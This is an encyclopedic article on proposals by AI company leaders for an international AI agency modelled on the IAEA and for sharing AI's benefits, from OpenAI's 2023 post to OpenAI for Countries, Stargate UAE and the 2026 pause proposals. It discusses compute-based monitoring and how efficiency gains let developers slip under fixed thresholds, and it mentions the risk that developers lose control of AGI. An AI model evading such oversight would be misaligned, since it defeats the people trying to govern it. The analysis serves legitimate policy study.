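# AI lab leaders' proposals for an "IAEA for AI" and for sharing AI's benefits worldwide

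## The nuclear bargain and OpenAI's proposal of May 2023

Since May 2023 the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have called for an international body to oversee the most advanced AI systems. They cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has promoted civil nuclear technology and checked that states do not divert it to weapons. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the comparison well known, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has drawn it too. The same companies have promised to spread the benefits of AI across the world, for instance by giving other countries computing power, use of AI models or a share of the money made from AI. The nuclear bargain tied shared benefits to oversight, because countries got help with civil technology in return for accepting limits and inspection. The AI proposals vary in how closely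 they link the two and in who would have to accept the limits.

### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear bargain began with *Atoms for Peace* (1953), an address to the UN General Assembly in which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in farming, medicine and generating electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the plan could start without the mutual suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would cause. The agency's statute added inspectors to the plan in 1956.

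Under the IAEA's statute, a state that wants help with a nuclear project applies to the agency's board. If the board approves, the state signs an agreement not to use the help for any military purpose and to accept safeguards, the agency's system of declarations, material accounting and inspections. The agency examines the facility's design and requires operating records. Its inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data", then check that the material in the records is there. They report a breach to the Director General, and the board informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach, the board can cut off the help and ask for the materials back.

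These safeguards covered only what the agency had supplied or what a state had volunteered. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 went much further. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to make or acquire them, and accepted safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear energy and were promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear powers promised not to pass weapons on, and to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming, but the treaty did not require them to accept inspections. All parties also agreed to export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, which tied access to restraint. Most of the obligations fell on the recipients, and Kenneth Payne, writing in *The Spectator*, calls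 the result "winners justice".

The nuclear bargain offered civil technology to any state in the system, expressly including those in poorer regions, on the condition that they stay away from weapons. An international inspectorate checked that they did. Any later proposal for AI can be examined in the same way, by asking what is offered, to whom, on what condition, and who checks.

### "Something like an IAEA"

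Altman and fellow OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published their version on 22 May 2023 in a short OpenAI blog post, *Governance of superintelligence*. By superintelligence they meant AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations.

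OpenAI first proposed that the leading developers coordinate, and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation backing the agreement. Either arrangement would restrain the leading developers, including OpenAI.

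The post doesn't give a figure for the yearly cap or a unit for measuring it. A possible unit came later, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to a single scale of capability. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A cap at half that rate would have spread the same improvement over two years. The scale treats capability as one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. A developer could therefore stay under a general cap and still advance quickly in one dangerous skill.

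The organisation behind such a pact would be "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would be subject to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deploy their systems and how they secure them. The power to restrict deployment goes beyond the IAEA's statute, which lets the agency check that a reactor is safe and serves no military purpose but gives it no power over how many reactors a country builds.

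OpenAI's post offers less on enforcement than the IAEA, its model. The IAEA can at least withdraw the help it has given, but the proposed AI authority would have given none to withdraw. Altman and his co-authors did not say what would happen to a developer or government that refused an inspection, who would sit on the authority's board, or who would pay for it. The IAEA's statute covers board membership and funding in detail, and gives ten board seats to the members most advanced in atomic technology. Altman and his co-authors fairly called their text a starting point.

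They suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might one day require. Individual countries could then put the requirements into effect, and the international authority would come last. They wanted it to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to the survival or future of humanity, and to leave questions such as what an AI may say to each country. They thought companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They judged the risks of the systems of 2023 to be in line with those of other internet technologies. Quartz remarked at the time that it was unclear which models would fall below the threshold and which would need the licence that Altman had recommended to the US Congress a week earlier.

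The IAEA also promotes civil nuclear technology, but the post proposed no counterpart to this work. OpenAI expected superintelligence to bring astonishing economic growth and a better quality of life, and it wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits on AI systems, though it did not yet know how. But the post proposed no fund, no pool of computing power and no obligation to supply models to countries that could not build their own. OpenAI addressed access later, through its OpenAI for Countries programme in 2025 and Altman's July 2026 proposal for a forum that would offer access in return for following rules.

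OpenAI's plan also differs from the NPT in whom it would inspect. NPT inspectors go to states that do not have nuclear weapons, while OpenAI's plan would send inspectors to the developers closest to the dangerous technology, wherever they are. A country with no advanced AI industry would give up nothing when it signed, and would be restricted only if one of its own companies or laboratories reached the threshold. Its only benefit would be some protection from other people's accidents, if the scheme worked.

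### What an inspector could count

Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. OpenAI's post "Governance of superintelligence" suggests that tracking energy and compute, the computing power used to train or run models, could make oversight of AI feasible. This idea has a sound physical basis, because a large training run needs many specialised chips in buildings with a large power supply.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, and spends 40% of its capacity on useful work, completes about 3.5 × 10^21 useful operations in 100 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 40 megawatts. An inspector with chip sales records and access to electricity data would have a reasonable chance of finding a site like that.

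The difficulty is that training methods improve, and each improvement lowers the number of operations that a given result requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on an earlier estimate of about threefold. With the same chips and the same 100 days, a model of equal capability would need:

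| When the developer trains it | Efficiency gain of threefold a year | Efficiency gain of sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 29,000 chips, 40 MW |
| One year later | 9,600 chips, 14 MW | 4,800 chips, 7 MW |
| Two years later | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 800 chips, 1.1 MW |

After one year at the sixfold rate, a developer who stretched the run from 100 days to a full year would need only about 1,300 chips and less than 2 megawatts. None of these figures account for better hardware, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates gives about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year.

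A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover the model in the first row but not its equals in the other two. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An agency using that threshold would have had no authority over these models.

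The agency could lower the compute threshold every year to hold capability constant, but it would then have to monitor a growing number of smaller computing centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore concludes that the monitored share of the world's compute must either expand or be large from the beginning. Altman and his co-authors wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year while the number of actors building it rises, and argued from this that stopping it would take something close to global surveillance. The same fall in cost makes a fixed threshold less effective. This matters less for the few companies already known to be at the frontier, since an agency could inspect them by name without relying on a count of operations. But a fixed threshold would no longer reveal developers that nobody was watching.

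In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model compresses text. Companies would individually adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. This is close to the yearly cap proposed in 2023, but it specifies a unit of measurement and involves no international authority. Kaplan welcomed the suggestion and published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but identified three drawbacks to basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

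### Reception in 2023

Politicians took to the idea quickly. On 12 June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today", as Global News reported, but added that "only member states can create it". On his own, he could appoint only an advisory body to review how the world governs AI and make recommendations; MalaysiaNow (2023) reported plans to start on it by the end of the year. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported the idea, according to SBS News' *There are growing calls for a global AI watchdog* (2023), and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Altman was making much the same case on a tour of world capitals. In India, he summarised the thinking behind the IAEA as "OK, very dangerous technology, let's all put (in) some guard rails",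 as quoted by OODA Loop, leaving out Eisenhower's offer of fuel and electricity.

People with inside knowledge of the nuclear system were less enthusiastic. An essay from CIRSD, a policy centre in Belgrade, lists Altman and the AI experts Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus as supporters of an IAEA for AI, and several nuclear specialists as opponents.

Ian Stewart, one of those specialists, argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023) that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, whereas everyone understood what a nuclear weapon does. Stewart concluded from nuclear history that states act together only once they agree that a threat is real and agree on what it is. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, the article also argued that private companies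 dominate AI and that inspectors cannot safeguard AI as they do nuclear material because it is intangible.

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023) made the point about material more forcefully in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London institute Chatham House. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so whoever controls these controls the weapon, and inspectors can detect even the tiniest traces of the material. AI, by contrast, is general-purpose software that companies design for mass use, and open-source versions circulate freely. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and worried that talk of one drew attention away from harms already under way. They preferred staged release with audits and risk assessments, of the kind the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines; a scientific panel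 like the one on climate change; or a body like the International Telecommunication Union, which revises its rules at regular conferences.

The judgement about evidence dates from June 2023, when GPT-4 was three months old, and it has become outdated faster than the rest. Stewart's condition remains more relevant because it concerns what governments agree on, not what laboratories can show. OpenAI had already hinted at the obvious reply to the argument from material: the software may be intangible, but the chips that train it are not. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues made that reply more fully in July, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They noted that advanced AI depends on large computing resources, that inspections of big data centres would be "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards", and that automated monitoring might check a training run without exposing a state's secrets.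 They also cited estimates that the compute cost of a given level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall nearly that fast. Chips can stand in for uranium only as long as the dangerous models are also the expensive ones, so on this narrower point Afina and Lewis have the stronger argument over time.

The Food and Drug Administration's method suits products on their way to market. OpenAI feared the development of superintelligence as well as its release, and a check before release would come too late to address the dangers of development.

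Critics disagreed about whether the IAEA had worked in its own field. Afina and Lewis call its safeguarding extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, and object only that the success does not transfer to AI. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute attacked the agency's record in *The Wall Street Journal*, under a headline declaring that the model had already failed. Quartz pointed to North Korea, which joined the agency in 1974, expelled its inspectors and left in 1994, and to a former director general's complaint that budget cuts made it hard to keep up with inspections. The nuclear framing has continued to draw objections. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

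A different complaint concerned OpenAI's sincerity. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported for *TIME* on documents obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. In September 2022 OpenAI had sent European officials a seven-page paper arguing that the EU's planned AI Act should not treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk", a label that brings strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of the precursor to ChatGPT. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the wording OpenAI had opposed and gave powerful general models a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now described the company's message as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI said that policymakers had requested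 the paper and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The lobbying does not strictly contradict the blog post, which also asks for light regulation of existing systems and strict regulation of future ones. Still, under the two together, the burden of regulation would fall entirely on future products that OpenAI did not yet sell, and the first step toward an agency would be the companies' own voluntary commitments.

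### A body for access

The paper by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues covers sharing the technology, the half of the nuclear bargain that the blog post lacks. (Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind is its first author; the efficiency estimate above comes from Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI.) Its eleven authors include three from Google DeepMind, academics such as Yoshua Bengio, and one OpenAI employee, Miles Brundage, who is thanked in the blog post. The paper describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to models. An Advanced AI Governance Organization, the most similar of the four to OpenAI's proposed agency, would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to societies that the market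 serves poorly.

The paper's precedents for the Collaborative are Gavi, the international vaccine partnership, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, contract with AI companies, price access fairly, and pay for the education and infrastructure without which access is of little use. It could also offer its safe technology to countries on the condition that they join a governance regime, for example by regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military development. This condition would complete the nuclear bargain, since the countries receiving access would also accept restraint, but the paper describes this part of the plan as more speculative than the rest.

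Poor countries face much deeper obstacles than lack of access to AI, and the authors doubted that a Collaborative would be a better use of development money than the alternatives. A second worry, harder to solve by technical means, is that the most capable AI models are general-purpose, so the same model may help a chemist make a medicine or a poison. A reactor, by contrast, needs fuel well below weapons grade, which gives inspectors a clear limit to enforce. The IAEA can also ask for its uranium back, whereas a country that holds a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can keep them whatever it later does. To retain any hold over its members, a Collaborative would therefore have to let them use models on computers it controls.

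Access to AI may also be a weaker inducement than access to nuclear technology. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that anyone can use various AI tools, while not everyone has access to civil nuclear technology. A government whose citizens already have a good chatbot will not accept inspectors to get another. It might accept them in exchange for large amounts of computing power, or for models that the companies do not otherwise release. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues mention computing resources as a possible inducement, and note that a small number of countries hold most of the cloud industry and the chip supply. The terms of any such offer would depend on those few governments as much as on the companies.

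## 2024 and 2025: access offered to partner countries

In 2024 Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, began to argue in print that the United States and its allies could offer access to AI to countries that took their side. Hassabis stayed closer to the nuclear model and still wanted an international monitor. In May 2025 OpenAI turned the offer into a commercial programme called OpenAI for Countries.

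### Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in *The Washington Post* on 25 July 2024, Altman described a strategic choice between democratic and authoritarian AI (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, *Fortune*). He asked the US government for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power, clear rules on exports, and new international arrangements. He told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition". He wanted the added security partly to ensure that the coalition "maintains the lead in current and future models" (quoted in Lockwood, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*).

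Altman gave the IAEA a single sentence, in which he recalled having suggested a similar agency and called it one possible model among several. Another option was to link the AI safety institutes, which Britain, Japan and other governments had set up to test advanced models, and to create an investment fund alongside them. Countries that committed to "democratic AI protocols" could draw on the fund to expand their computing capacity. He also mentioned ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, and he wanted a role for the global south and a continuing dialogue with China.

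With this fund, Altman tied access to rules, which OpenAI's 2023 post had not done. He offered compute to countries that accepted the protocols, but he did not define the protocols or say who would pay into the fund or who would decide that a country had broken the rules. The burden also shifted from the leading developers, who were to accept inspection under the 2023 proposal, to the recipient countries, which were to accept conditions while the leaders stayed ahead. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety rules, complained in *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that the agenda lacked concrete safety proposals. That is a little harsh, given the safety institutes, but Altman did not propose any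 limit on what OpenAI could build.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October 2024. Most of it describes what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and work once "the risks had been addressed", as Amodei later put it in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the section on peace and governance, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would distribute AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain.

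Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace. In both cases, the leading power shares a technology to gain support for an order it prefers. However, Eisenhower named the Soviet Union as one of the powers that had to take part in the talks, and it joined the IAEA at its founding, whereas Amodei's coalition would isolate its rivals until they gave in. Recipients would have to support the coalition politically, but the essay includes no inspections or limits on what they may build. Amodei asks only the coalition's adversaries to hold back from developing powerful AI.

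Hassabis's version was closer to OpenAI's original post. In 2025 he called for a "CERN for AGI", modelled on the European physics laboratory that many states fund together, to carry out the final research towards AGI jointly and as safely as possible. He would pair it with a body like the IAEA to monitor unsafe projects and deal with them, and with a kind of technical United Nations through which many countries would help decide how to use the systems. Hassabis did not make countries' part in the research or their say over deployment conditional on good behaviour, and his monitoring body would restrain developers in any country.

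At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios (2025) that rules on AI work only when most nations agree to them. In June, he called cooperation necessary but "difficult" in the current geopolitical context, according to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). An interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing, and he replied, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

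### What there is to share, and why anyone would

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides benefit sharing into three forms. A country can receive inputs such as computing power and data, access to finished AI systems, or part of the money that AI earns.

The forms differ in how much independence they give the recipient and how much danger they carry. With enough compute, a country can train its own models, including dangerous ones, and use them without anyone's permission. Access to a company's model over the internet costs less and leaves the company's safeguards in place, but the company can withdraw that access. Money doesn't directly spread dangerous capabilities, and a government can spend it on whatever the country needs most, such as clinics. Giving money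 also requires the largest sacrifice, because companies or their home governments have to give up revenue.

Dennis and colleagues also identify three motives. The first is economic growth and development that includes poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, or those countries' ability to shape and run their own AI. The third is geopolitical and includes winning partners for AI governance. Altman's coalition and Amodei's entente are based mainly on the third. A donor with this motive will choose recipients for their strategic value, and the countries with the most to offer are seldom the poorest.

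### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May as part of Stargate, the venture with Oracle and SoftBank that was building its American data centres. It said many governments had asked for their own Stargates. The programme would help partner countries build data centres within their borders and provide their citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, for use in health care, education and public services. OpenAI and local investors would invest in a national start-up fund, and the company would keep developing security controls for its models and the buildings that house them.

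In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate and thus, in OpenAI's words, "in continued US-led AI leadership". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that they would also help pay for the infrastructure in their own countries, and that expansion abroad would be one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. In the terms used by Dennis and colleagues, partners get compute and access to models but no share of AI's earnings, and they send money to the United States rather than receiving it.

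The US government coordinates the programme with OpenAI, and its export controls determine which chips can leave the country. OpenAI's separate document on security lists guiding principles that include extending "our technology leadership" and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so partners can expect good facilities but not the best ones. Nobody may access OpenAI's models or information systems without its direct approval. OpenAI also reviews the risks before each deployment of a new model, because some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations.

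OpenAI can switch the models off because they run under its control. In August 2025, it gave up some of that control by adding its new open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, to the programme (*Open weights and AI for all*, 2025).

### Stargate UAE

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, based on a new technology agreement between the two governments. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced that the first gigawatt would be a Stargate cluster, with 200 megawatts to open in 2026. The UAE would invest in American Stargate sites and become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". OpenAI added that the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population,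 but did not promise those users any particular price or amount of computing.

G42, an Emirati AI company, pays for the buildings of the Stargate UAE data centre, while OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The UAE thus finances capacity that its American partner needs, and in exchange gains an industry and a claim on American chips.

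Those chips require US licences. Gulf Today (2025) cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips. The whole gigawatt has room for about 510,000. Epoch AI reports that G42, Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, and at that rate filling it would take about five years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. These would draw about 68 megawatts, about a third of the first stage's 200. Washington can therefore judge how the UAE behaves before it releases each further batch, which gives it more leverage than a single large delivery would.

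In return for the chips, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and guard against the diversion of US technology.

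Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts were complete. The rest of the campus was less certain. Iranian missiles and drones had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the government was revising them, and four of the six expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single one. Officials were considering air defences and underground halls. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Power is another constraint, since the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

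### Who the partners are

The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, each with a differently structured deal. Malta and Chile joined later that year, bringing the total to at least thirteen by December. The table lists twelve partners whose agreements are public, with their World Bank income groups as of mid-2025. It includes the members of OpenAI's education programme, as named in Developments Today's *OpenAI is making schools a government-scale AI market*.

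| Partner | Income group | Main content of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | High | Data centre, ChatGPT nationwide, education |
| Norway | High | Data centre, with OpenAI as first customer |
| Malta | High | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens |
| Chile | High | Training for civil servants, help for start-ups |
| Greece | High | Secondary schools, start-ups |
| Estonia | High | ChatGPT Edu in secondary schools |
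| Italy (its university rectors' conference), Slovakia, Singapore, Trinidad and Tobago | High | Education |
| Kazakhstan | Upper middle | Education |
| Jordan | Lower middle | Education |

Ten of the twelve countries are high-income and none is low-income. Jordan is the only lower-middle-income country, and its agreement covers education but no data centre. A looser count would include Argentina, an upper-middle-income country where OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent to explore a large data centre. Price explains much of this pattern. Reuters puts the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion, about twice the yearly output of Rwanda's economy, and a programme that asks partners to help fund the infrastructure will not bring compute to countries like Rwanda. Even rich countries are not guaranteed access. OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026, according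 to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*.

Most of the later agreements are modest. Chile's memorandum of November 2026 is non-binding and includes no investment or purchase, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). The two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork and decide later what each will contribute. The US Commerce Department supports the agreement through a programme that promotes American AI exports.

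### Alignment, security and danger

A country that receives AI can be asked to align politically, to secure chips and models, or to limit dangerous development. The UAE's known terms are strong on the first two. It distanced itself from China, invested in America, and accepted reporting requirements and safeguards against diversion. No published term limits the size of the models it may train, requires it to test them for dangerous abilities, or lets an outside body inspect its projects, even though Abu Dhabi has its own developers, including the state institute behind the Falcon models. The first stage includes 100,000 chips, more than three times the 29,000 needed for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations.

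Security rules reduce some dangers. Guarding a model's weights protects everyone, because a thief could strip out the model's safeguards. But these rules only keep dangerous AI away from outsiders, and don't stop those who legitimately hold the chips and models from building something worse. OpenAI's review before each deployment, which it applies to itself, comes closest to a safety limit.

Two weeks before Altman's article, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, published *Chips for Peace* in *Lawfare* in July 2024. He proposed that the United States and its allies found a club whose members would regulate frontier AI at home to protect public safety, share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and together prevent non-members from undercutting either commitment. The club would enforce these commitments through export controls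 on chips and cloud computing, with chips playing the role that uranium plays in nuclear controls.

O'Keefe's plan ties access to restraint more closely than anything the companies offered in these two years. Members would have to regulate their own leading developers and any in the countries receiving benefits. This also makes the plan politically difficult, because the United States would have had to regulate first, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI safety. The club would also lose leverage as training methods improved, though it could partly offset this by supplying each new generation of chips only to members in good standing.

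### The UN's advisers and the dispute over dependence

The advisory body that Guterres had planned in 2023 published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. James Manyika of Google and the Spanish official Carme Artigas co-chaired the body. The members considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one yet. They thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, they proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office at the UN.

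The UN's advisers recommended a global fund for AI, with money and in-kind contributions from governments and companies. It would give developers in countries without adequate facilities shared computing power, data and testing tools. The advisers noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country, and that 118 countries, mostly in the global south, had joined none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. The fund Altman had proposed two months earlier would also have paid for compute, but only for countries that adopted democratic protocols. The UN fund would allocate support by need, so it would serve poor countries better but give nobody leverage over dangerous development.

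OpenAI's programme drew a different complaint, that it makes countries dependent on one American company. The Decoder, a German technology site, found few concrete commitments in OpenAI's plans for Europe, and saw little role for Europe beyond "a market and infrastructure provider for U.S.-led AI". *OpenAI en Chile* (2026), a column in the Chilean newspaper El Mostrador, accepted that the state may use OpenAI's tools but warned that haste to modernise could give a corporation disproportionate influence over capacities and priorities that the public should decide.

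Partner governments judge the exchange differently. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, stressed that Chile was the first Latin American country to establish such a direct collaboration (Cooperativa, *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA*, 2026). The stated aims are faster official procedures, data protection, and better services in areas such as health (24 Horas, *Chile y OpenAI sellan inédito acuerdo en Latinoamérica para modernizar servicios públicos*). OpenAI argues that data centres inside a country support that country's data sovereignty. *Gitex 2026* (Cabral, 2026) paraphrases George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the programme, as telling a Dubai conference in December 2026 that governments, not Altman, are in charge of AI ambitions.

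Osborne has a point about small agreements like Chile's, which a government can easily leave. Local data centres also protect a country's records from some foreign interference, but not its supply of models. In June 2026 a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A ministry that had built its services on such a model would have had no say, wherever its servers were.

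The word "democratic" is harder to defend. OpenAI's own examples of democratic AI include preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". The UAE is a federation of hereditary rulers, and the American monitoring group Freedom House rates it "not free". Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. One can argue that it is better for such a state to run American models under American security rules than to run Chinese ones, but that argument is about alliances, not democracy. Amodei's entente is open to a similar objection. Current Affairs called his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic".

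The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2024 that the entente strategy harms America's own security, however democratic the coalition's members are. His reason was that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that won the race would lose control of what it had built. On that view, a bargain that restrains only rivals and recipients does not restrain the developers most likely to lose control of AGI.

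## January to August 2026: a forum that would trade access for following rules

In 2026 the companies returned to the idea of an agency, now warning that superintelligence might be close. At the AI summit in New Delhi on 19 February, Altman said that early versions of superintelligence could be only a couple of years away. He thought that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI, and he wanted it to be able to respond rapidly when circumstances changed.

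Altman also warned that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin". He thought people needed agency and power as well as tools and wealth. He accepted that some things go wrong when many people share control, but preferred that to totalitarian control by a few. One risk he named was that open-source biology models could help people create new pathogens. He proposed building up defences across society in response, and attached no condition to any country's access.

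### From New Delhi to Évian

On 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a US-led body like the IAEA with China as a member (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). It could grow out of links between the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models, and other countries' AI safety institutes.

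Linking existing institutes would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but the network would have no more power than its member institutes. OpenAI wanted the US to require government testing of the most advanced models. But the Trump administration was preparing an order that relied on voluntary review, and White House officials had already indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

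Anthropic made a different request on 4 June. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. In one experiment, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do with correct training answers, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

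Anthropic concluded that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Quartz (2026) described this as a request for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down together. Anthropic promised that its research arm would help build the systems a credible pause requires. Its request would restrain the leading developers, including Anthropic, and did not offer other countries access.

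OpenAI asked for something similar four days later. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts, reduce catastrophic risk and make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They also promised to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Their proposal contains both halves of the nuclear bargain, access and rules, but doesn't make access depend on following the rules. People would get their personal AGI whatever their governments did, and the organisation would have no part in distributing it.

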